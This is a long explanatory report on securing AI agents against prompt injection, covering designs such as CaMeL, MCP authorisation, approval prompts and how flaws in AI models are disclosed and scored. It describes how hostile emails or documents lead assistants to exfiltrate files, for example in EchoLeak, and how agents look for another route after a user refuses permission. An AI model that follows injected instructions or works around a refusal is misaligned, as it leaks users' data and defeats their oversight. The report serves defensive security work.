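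*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents too. Capabilities would limit what an agent can reach, but the agent must still use the right one for each action. In the compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model chooses its actions after reading Maria's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text. If it has capabilities for both the merger plan and outgoing mail, the stranger may be able to get it to email the plan out.

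### Removing one ability at a time

Suppose Maria's assistant can read messages from outside the company, open her private files and send mail to any address. A stranger can then send a message that instructs the assistant to find the merger plan in her files and mail it back. The company can block this attack by removing any one of the three abilities.

| Ability removed | What a stranger can no longer do | Paths to data loss that remain | What Maria loses |
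|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside messages | Email instructions to the assistant | Hostile text in shared files or in messages that colleagues forward | Summaries of customers' messages and replies to them |
| Opening private files | Obtain the merger plan from her files | Private information in the mailbox itself | Answers that depend on a contract or a price list |
| Sending mail outside the company | Receive the plan by email | Web addresses that carry data, or a colleague whom the assistant's message deceives | Automatic replies to customers |

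The remaining paths need separate controls. Without access to files, the assistant could still send a stranger last week's correspondence, so the company should also let it read only the conversation it is answering. If it couldn't send mail outside the company, the assistant could still display a picture from the stranger's website. Maria's computer would request the picture from an address that the assistant had written, and that address could contain a sentence from the merger plan. The company can prevent this by blocking outside pictures and links.

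*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also warns against assuming that mail within a company is safe. A hijacked assistant could ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. It could also delete or hide a message that Maria needs, and none of the three removals prevents that.

For someone like Maria, it probably makes most sense to stop the assistant from sending anything externally and have it write drafts instead. She can still use it with both customers' messages and her files, and sending a draft herself takes seconds. A support desk that answers thousands of messages automatically would do better to remove the assistant's access to private files. The company can also apply the limit to one task at a time, for example by blocking private files once the assistant opens an outside message.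 Access-control software can enforce this, but the administrator has to know that the model's decisions may be unreliable once it reads hostile text.

### Designs that place security outside the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

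- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model decides on its actions before it reads any outside data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- **Dual LLM:** a planning model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads the text but has no tools.
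- **Code-then-execute:** the planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs.
- **Context minimisation:** the system deletes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's prompt, before the model's next step.

In a plan-then-execute design, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss before reading any entries. A hostile calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change the email's contents. With map-reduce, an assistant that collects invoices for the accounts department would use a separate model to check whether each file is an invoice. A hostile file could then do no more than get itself included among the invoices.

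Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning its actions in advance, because the sequence of actions rarely depends on what a message says. Planning in advance is less suitable for an open-ended request such as "deal with whatever Bob is asking for", because the assistant can't know which actions are required until it has read Bob's message.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a program written in advance with checks on the data. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send Anna, a customer, the file that Anna requests in her latest message. The planning model sees only Maria's request and writes a program with four steps:

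1. Fetch Anna's latest message.
2. Have the reading model extract the name of the file.
3. Open that file.
4. Send it to Anna.

If an attacker has taken over Anna's account, the message may also contain an instruction to forward Maria's whole inbox. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so that instruction fails. But the attacker can still name the merger plan as the file he wants.

To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where the value came from and who may read it, and that the software running the program checks them against a policy before each tool call. Anna isn't allowed to read the merger plan, so step 4 fails.

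CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add actions to the program and that every tool call obeys the policy, but not that a summary of a hostile document is accurate. The protection also depends on the company's records of who may read what. If someone has labelled the merger plan as readable by customers, CaMeL will send it to them. Fisher and Galluzzo note that overly broad permissions are a long-standing problem.

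#### What the tests found

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to text meant to redirect them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. CaMeL can reduce usefulness much more in other settings. In *The Devil is in the Context*, an agent with CaMeL failed to complete most of its tasks. An agent that must write a correct program before seeing the data is likely to do badly when the data contains surprises.

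Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether the guarantee still holds when several agents work together. They built a system in which a coordinating agent called on one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. CaMeL protected each of the three agents. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

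The database agent and the coordinator both followed their programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the hostile instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as a trusted user's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data.

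On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two figures is tiny, but an attacker who knows how a system passes messages can exploit the weakness behind it, as the Slack example shows. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models. These experiments used no policies on data, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the agents' actions.

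*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can check a program against those rules before it runs. Designing any of these systems takes expertise in both security and language models. A security engineer can write a rule about who may read a file, but it takes someone who knows language models to notice that a summary can carry an instruction from one agent to the next.

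### Standards in late 2026

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to mail, files and other services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of its developer kits above 400 million. The version released that July uses OAuth, the system behind many websites' requests to access a user's account elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes roughly the following exchange when an assistant first tries to use a protected file server:

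1. The file server refuses the request and indicates which authorisation server to use and which permission the assistant needs, such as reading files.
2. The user approves the request in a browser.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that file server.
4. The assistant includes the token in every request, and the file server checks that it is the intended recipient.

A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on. Otherwise, a dishonest calendar server operator could take the token Maria's assistant presents and use it to open her files.

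If the assistant later needs to change a file, the server identifies the missing permission, and the assistant requests a new token. Under the specification, that request includes the assistant's earlier permissions as well as the new one. This prevents a long task from failing partway through, but it also tends to make permissions accumulate, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

Authorisation remains optional in MCP. Tools that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the assistant are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment instead, and those credentials can be long-lived keys of the kind Fisher and Galluzzo criticise.

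*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements to authorisation in the July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and concludes that none is a fundamentally new concept. Engineers who already run OAuth for a company should therefore find most of the system familiar. The protocol controls which services an agent may use, but a hijacked agent's request carries the same valid token as a legitimate one.

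An extension that became stable in June 2026 moves these decisions from users to administrators. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog, employees log in once, and their assistant connects automatically to every server the company has approved for their role. This gives the company one policy and one audit trail. However, it could also let an assistant read outside mail, open private files and send messages freely from an employee's first day, unless an administrator reviews the combination of services as well as each one.

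NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on how to prevent or limit prompt injection (NIST, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". NIST had released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but was still asking whether a demonstration would be the best next step. Companies deploying agents in 2026 therefore have established identity standards, but no finished NIST guide to applying them.

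### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask the user before they take an important step. This could stop a confused deputy, since Maria would know she never asked to send anyone the merger plan. But she has to notice the problem, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide stolen text in characters that don't appear on the screen. They also note that reviewing an email is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

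People also stop reading approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found related problems in a larger set of cases. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request hadn't given the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request may show a short command that runs a script but not what the script does. These reports can't show how often approval requests prevented harm, because such cases are less likely to be reported.

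Users who turn off approval may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. That can work for a programmer who is following the screen, but interrupting an agent can't recall an email it has already sent to a stranger.

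Developers have tried several ways to make agents ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan, and others that are allowed to act freely inside a sandbox. It identifies screening actions by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, but reported in May 2026 that no commercial product used it. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model decides whether to ask the user, seems at least closely related. An attacker may be able to fool the model that does the screening.

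*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission. If Maria refuses to let her assistant email a file, it might try to share the file through a link. A refusal therefore has to cover the result, in this case sharing the file, and not just one command.

Users seem willing to grant narrower permissions when the software makes this easy. With the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. One common rule allowed email only to addresses at a particular company.

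Suppose Maria's assistant asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is hostile. She would see a hostile request about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Reading each request carefully for 20 seconds would take her about 17 minutes a day. If the assistant asked only before sending private files to a new address, she might see two requests a day and spend 40 seconds on them. An attacker who has taken over a regular customer's account could avoid triggering that request because the address isn't new, so the company would still need a rule about which files that customer may receive.

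## Can flaws in a model be reported, ranked and patched like software flaws?

Restricting what Maria's assistant can open and whom it can email limits the damage from a flaw, but the flaw remains until someone repairs it. For ordinary software, vulnerability management follows a settled routine:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and works out how to trigger it.
2. The supplier follows the researcher's instructions and reproduces it.
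3. The two agree when to publish the details, so that the supplier has time to prepare a repair. This is called coordinated disclosure.
4. An authorised organisation gives the flaw an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone refers to it by the same name.
5. Analysts score its severity from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
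6. The supplier releases a patch, and customers install it.
7. Someone repeats the attack to verify that it no longer works.

More than 530 organisations can issue CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many are suppliers that assign them to flaws in their own products.

### A faulty library and a leaky chatbot

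Suppose a library for loading models has a bug that lets a malicious file run a command, as unsafe file formats often do. Suppose also that a company fine-tuned a public chatbot on old support tickets, and a researcher gets it to reveal a customer's phone number.

| Step | Library | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The file runs the command every time | The prompt works on some attempts |
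| Version | Releases 2.0 to 2.3 | A combination of weights, instructions, filters and settings |
| Cause | A missing check in one function | Several conditions that together allow the leak |
| Severity | The attacker controls the user's account | Depends on how much leaks, and how often |
| Repair | Add the check | Several partial remedies |
| Verification | The file no longer runs the command | No leaks in a sample of attempts |

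A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the researcher's prompt works once in 50 attempts, an analyst who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.98¹⁰) and may reject the report. It takes about 150 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. The researcher should therefore report the number of attempts and successes, as well as the exact version and settings. Models also generate plausible but fake phone numbers, and only the company can check its tickets to see whether this one is real.

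By then the company may have changed the chatbot by editing its instructions or replacing its weights, which it can do without telling anyone. The cause is also harder to identify. The company trained the model on private tickets, the model memorised one, and nothing checked the answer before the researcher saw it. Changing any of these would have prevented the leak, but none is a coding mistake like the library's missing check.

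#### Scoring the leak

In CVSS version 3.1, an analyst chooses a category for each of eight properties, and a formula turns the choices into a score. Suppose the analyst decides that anyone can exploit the chatbot over the internet, with low complexity, no special privileges and no action by a victim. The part of the score for ease of exploitation is then

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

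If the attack exposes all the confidential information and does no other harm, the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which counts as high severity.

An attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect it to succeed repeatedly. A prompt that fails 49 times out of 50 doesn't seem to qualify, but someone who can send it 150 times for almost nothing will probably succeed at least once. If the analyst chooses high complexity instead, the complexity value drops from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score falls to 5.9. If the analyst also decides that leaking a few phone numbers is only a partial loss of confidentiality, the confidentiality value drops from 0.56 to 0.22 and the score falls to 3.7, which counts as low. All of these choices are defensible, so the score alone is a poor guide to how urgently the company should act.

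### Whether a leaky model gets an identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw that leaks a phone number seems to meet that definition. Under the rules, numbering authorities may not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on a product's use of AI, and they are to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. An authority that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign the identifier.

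Other rules are harder to apply to a model. Each record must name an affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, though an authority that can't yet determine the cause may now omit it temporarily. A flaw gets one identifier if several products share the vulnerable code, but each product should get its own if they don't or if the authority is unsure. Suppose the company had published its chatbot's weights and 1,000 other companies had fine-tuned them. The leak could need one identifier or 1,000, depending on whether altered weights count as shared code.

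Under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique also generally doesn't count as a vulnerability. That description fits most AI filters, though the rules don't mention them here. A researcher who gets a harmful request past a chatbot's classifier would therefore receive no identifier for the bypass, unless the classifier was fundamentally ineffective or had a specific flaw in its implementation.

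NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, thinks almost no models should get identifiers. Its paper *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that leaks training data is working as expected, and that the surrounding application should control who can query it and what it returns. An identifier that only restated a weakness all models share wouldn't help anyone fix it. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate backdoors, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track. Under this approach, the library's flaw would get an identifier but the chatbot's would not.

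NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is reasonable for weaknesses that every model shares. It is less convincing for the chatbot, because another model trained on the same tickets without the duplicates might leak far less, and anyone running a copy of the leaky one would want to know which they had. The people who run the CVE list still lean towards NVIDIA's view. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that a working group was drafting a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, and that it had found most problems in applications rather than in models.

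Suppliers' own policies differ widely. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The companies that did mention them were most willing to accept flaws that resemble conventional ones:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
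|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

These numbers are small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier. The reasons for exclusion match the difficulties with the chatbot. Five companies cited a lack of reproducibility, seven said the behaviour was expected, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw, including OpenAI, which used the phrase "cannot be fixed directly".

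### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that depended on a model's behaviour, did get an identifier, CVE-2025-32711. The company Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker could exploit it without the victim clicking on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the attack combined an outsider's email, Copilot's access to company content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out in a request.

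Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The lower figure matches the calculation above for a complete loss of confidentiality and no other harm. Judging that the attack also lets someone alter a little information, and also that it does harm beyond the component containing the flaw, would raise the score to 9.3. The second judgement is debatable for an assistant designed to read other programs' data.

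Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers and reported no known exploitation of customers. The fix blocked the attack that Aim Security had demonstrated, but most of the elements that made it possible remain. Copilot still has to read outsiders' emails and company documents to be useful, and its model may still follow instructions in them. Of the four elements, the route for sending data out is the easiest to remove permanently.

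Similar flaws appeared before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The attack also began with a hostile email, but the victim had to click on a link that carried the stolen data. A third flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers might have seen nothing.

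Testers who replayed one of these attacks after the fix would have learned little about the next one. Amazon responded more broadly to a leak in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links. This is somewhat less convenient for users, but it blocks every attack that needs a link, however the attacker words the email.

When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let an authority either treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier. If every variant gets a new identifier, the list will show several closed cases, and a customer could easily miss that they share an unfixed cause.

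### Repairing a model after release

The company with the leaky chatbot has several possible responses.

| Repair | Effect on the phone number | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the answers | Blocks the number in the forms the filter recognises | The model may spell it out in words |
| Fine-tune the model to refuse | Makes the model less likely to reveal it | The weights may still contain it, and other answers change |
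| Retrain without the ticket | Removes the number | The cost of a full training run, and other tickets may leak |
| Restrict the chatbot's tools | None, because the number is in the weights | The chatbot can do less |
| Withdraw the model | Ends the leak from the company's own service | Customers lose the service, and published copies remain |

Restricting tools would have worked much better against EchoLeak, because the data at risk was in files and messages outside the model. Someone who handles such reports has to find out early where the data came from, because permissions can protect a document but not a phone number the model has memorised.

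Filters work best when the defender can list what the model must not reveal. The company could check each answer against every phone number in its tickets, but it can't list every way of describing a customer's illness.

Evidence on the side effects of retraining comes mostly from experiments, not from suppliers' records of repairs. In *Thought-Transfer*, further training reduced a backdoor's success by 15%, but it also reduced the model's mathematics score by 20%. The protection gained by training against an attack may not last, as the failure of Meta SecAlign showed.

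A repair can also disappear by accident. If the company fine-tunes the chatbot to keep the number secret, then builds next year's version from the original weights, the leak may return. Programmers sometimes lose a patch in the same way, but a test that loads the malicious file will reveal the mistake in seconds. For the chatbot, 150 attempts without a leak would give 95% confidence that the old prompt now works less than 2% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. Neither figure applies to other prompts, so the company also needs someone to design new attacks against the repair.

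### More like bias than a bug?

Because of difficulties like these, some experts doubt that software is the right comparison. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Musser and colleagues on an expert workshop, records that several participants thought AI vulnerabilities resembled algorithmic bias more than software vulnerabilities in some important respects. It recommends that security researchers learn from fairness researchers, who have long studied how poor data and design choices lead to harm.

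Suppose the email provider's spam filter wrongly blocks 4% of messages written in one dialect and 1% of the rest. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The provider can collect more messages in that dialect and retrain, but the error rate won't reach zero and other groups' errors may rise. Someone has to decide what difference is acceptable. A chatbot that leaks once in 50 attempts requires the same kind of decision, and a security team used to marking flaws "fixed" or "open" may have little practice making it.

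The comparison is weaker where an attacker is involved. People who write in the dialect aren't looking for messages the filter will block, so an average error rate describes their experience fairly well. An attacker looks for one prompt that works and then keeps using it. EchoLeak also had a specific victim, a clear breach of confidentiality and a known repair date, none of which is typical of bias.

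In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose adapting the existing disclosure process. They argue that people report harm from AI in an ad hoc way, and that flaws in models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialised approach. Longpre and 33 co-authors made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). One co-author, writing for Bugcrowd, describes its main elements as standard protections for researchers, infrastructure for reports, and coordinated disclosure. The protections include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. Using the word "flaw" instead of "vulnerability" also lets people report biased or harmful output without first settling whether it is a security matter.

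Bugcrowd and HackerOne both earn money from running disclosure programmes for other companies, and HackerOne has endorsed the call for outside testing. But the figures from Piao and colleagues suggest that such programmes are needed. A researcher who finds a flaw at one of the 36% of companies without a reporting channel may have no one to report it to.

#### What CERT/CC has found

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, helps researchers and suppliers agree on how to disclose flaws. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* reports that it isn't always clear what people in AI expect from disclosure, or what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. Analysts also struggle to examine a model's internal workings, which are often obscure even to its developers.

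AI companies share other difficulties with earlier technology suppliers. CERT/CC compares suppliers' reactions to their first vulnerability report to the stages of grief, and it drew up much of its list after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015. The makers of those devices also had no one to receive reports and underestimated attackers. AI companies can presumably learn to handle reports as other suppliers did, but they will need more than experience to decide when a model that leaks less often counts as fixed.

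CERT/CC already handles some AI flaws much as it handles software flaws. In January 2025 it published a note on "Time Bandit", a way to get around ChatGPT-4o's restrictions, although most policies that mention jailbreaking exclude it. CERT/CC also accepts reports from FLARE-AI, a newer system for reporting AI flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, these reports enter the platform that CERT/CC already uses for software. Specialists in AI incidents and CERT/CC staff review them together and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. When several companies' models share a flaw, a single coordinator can save the researcher from having to persuade each company separately.

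### Too many reports

Teams that handle reports of software flaws have received far more of them in 2026, because language models have become good at finding flaws in code. In April, Stanley's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports to the open-source projects he works on. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of 70,135 new CVE identifiers for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025.

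At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates, and some referred to files or functions that didn't exist. Bad reports are harder to spot than they used to be because they are often as well written as good ones. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA, which maintains AI software, said that flaws had become easy to find, so the hard part was now validating and fixing them. Erick Galinkin, also of NVIDIA, said that reports written with AI often exaggerate severity, though models do better when they assess each CVSS property separately instead of producing a score directly.

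Other speakers warned against panic. Jerry Gamblin, who made the forecast, argued that only a small share of published vulnerabilities ever need urgent action. AI also helps with repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them.

The team behind the model-loading library is used to most of this work, but now has much more of it. A valid report identifies a missing check, and the team can confirm it by running one file. A company that maintains both a library and a chatbot has a harder choice, because confirming one chatbot report may take 150 attempts while hundreds of library reports wait. It could have a language model sort the reports, but Galinkin warned that such models can misjudge reports without any sign of error and can be manipulated. A vulnerability report is text from a stranger,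 so it can contain a prompt injection.

The CVE Program is trying to make people who use AI to find flaws do more of the work. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would, for an initial six months, let leading AI companies issue identifiers for flaws they discover in other suppliers' products. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix. When the supplier isn't an issuing authority, the AI company may issue the identifier after 72 hours if no other authority has done so. These requirements suit the library, where the evidence is a file and the fix is a few lines of code. Someone reporting the chatbot's flaw would have to submit a success rate as evidence and might have no fix to propose.

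## Do real attacks call for machine learning expertise or for conventional security?

A company that maintains both a model-loading library and a chatbot has to decide how many of its security staff need to understand models. The answer depends partly on how attackers succeed in practice, which experts disagree about.

### Three positions

Some people think learned behaviour creates failures that conventional security teams can't find or fix. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025), from a non-profit best known for web security advice, points out that attackers can get information from a language model by changing the meaning of an input, without exploiting any flawed code. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine learning systems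 or to detect and respond to attacks on them. Cattell and colleagues want a specialised process for disclosing flaws in models. The strongest version of this argument is that conventional teams don't know how to find a fault in the weights, and that only someone who can train and attack models can tell whether changing the weights has helped.

Others think that AI systems are software and that most losses come through familiar weaknesses. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff (of the security company CrowdStrike), Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications have no immediate need for a hardened model, because attackers have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. A malware author can hide a program from antivirus software with off-the-shelf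 "packing" tools. NVIDIA holds that most CVE identifiers belong to frameworks and applications, which also puts the main controls outside the model.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that the whole system needs testing. Attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through a model, so a team that tests only the model or only the software isn't imitating a real attacker. Secure components can be insecure in combination, and a system that contains an insecure model can still be secure if the right controls surround the model.

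Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers may not reflect what teams do for paying clients.

These positions overlap more than they appear to. David C thinks prompt injection is a new kind of flaw, but his main remedy is to restrict the model's privileges, a conventional security measure. OWASP wrote its guide for existing security staff, so it evidently thinks they can learn to handle these incidents.

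### How attackers get past phishing detectors

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial machine learning a low priority. As evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) report in conference slides that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

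A security company provided data from a working phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that closer examination of 100 possibly adversarial pages showed attackers cropping, masking or stretching company logos.

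A contest in 2021 gave similar results. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an attack took.

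Real systems also make gradients hard to estimate. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many attempts. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped.

The phishing data came from one company and one month. More seriously, it included only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker who used gradients well could have made the detector confident that a page was safe, and the analysts would never have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

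More recent papers repeat the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues to say that no gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are known. It does explain that such attacks are difficult because outsiders can't see the model or query it freely, and because the model's input measurements constrain one another.

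However, attackers may not need gradients to exploit the same weakness that gradient attacks do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. Sophisticated attacks have also become easier since 2022 because AI agents can now design them, as *Claudini* showed.

### What practitioners report

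Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow, and described what happened as follows:

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Too vague to classify | 9 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Evasion or poisoning | 5 |
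| Conventional attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |

Even the five attacks on machine learning are doubtful evidence of a need for machine learning expertise. Two concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. This was real data poisoning, but good management might have prevented it more easily than machine learning expertise.

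The survey recruited people through personal contacts and online communities, so its percentages may not hold for the industry. Only 28.7% of respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and the others may not have recognised an attack.

A larger survey of 271 practitioners, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), covered what outsiders could do to a company's model rather than what they had done. About a third (34.6%) described systems open to evasion by an outsider without the weights, but 4.1% described systems where an outsider also had the weights. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data. Each of the six kinds of attack in the survey was possible against at least some systems, but researchers often assumed more access than attackers would get. Most of the poisoning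 papers it considered assumed the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data.

That last criticism is now somewhat weaker, because Souly and colleagues have since shown that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, whatever their share of the training data. Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from other organisations, so someone could poison their systems without touching their data. The survey excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and it closed in July 2023, before companies widely used agents.

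*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organisations hadn't followed established security and privacy practices, which supports the view that familiar weaknesses matter most. Access control sometimes protected against direct attacks on AI, but there was little research on what else worked.

### When hardening a model is worth the cost

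Raff and colleagues support their position with a simple cost model. Let *A* be an ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by hardening it, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *k* the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

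*k* · *p* · (*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*) · *z*

The left side is the harm from attacks that hardening prevents, and the right side is the harm from the extra ordinary errors it causes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, so that *k* = 1, this simplifies to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, hardening is then worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points, but hardened CIFAR-10 models lose an average of 7.6 points.

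With a loss of 7.6 points and the other numbers unchanged, hardening becomes worthwhile once an attack does about nine times as much damage as an ordinary error. An attack would probably never do that much damage to a shop that counts customers, but it easily could to a bank that approves loans. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage from attacks and ordinary errors can differ by orders of magnitude.

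The share of inputs that are attacks is harder to establish. One recommended method is to carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If a sample of 1,000 contained no attacks, the company could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about 0.3% of inputs. Hardening would then be worthwhile only if an attack cost at least 29 times as much as an ordinary error. The check works only if reviewers can recognise an attack.

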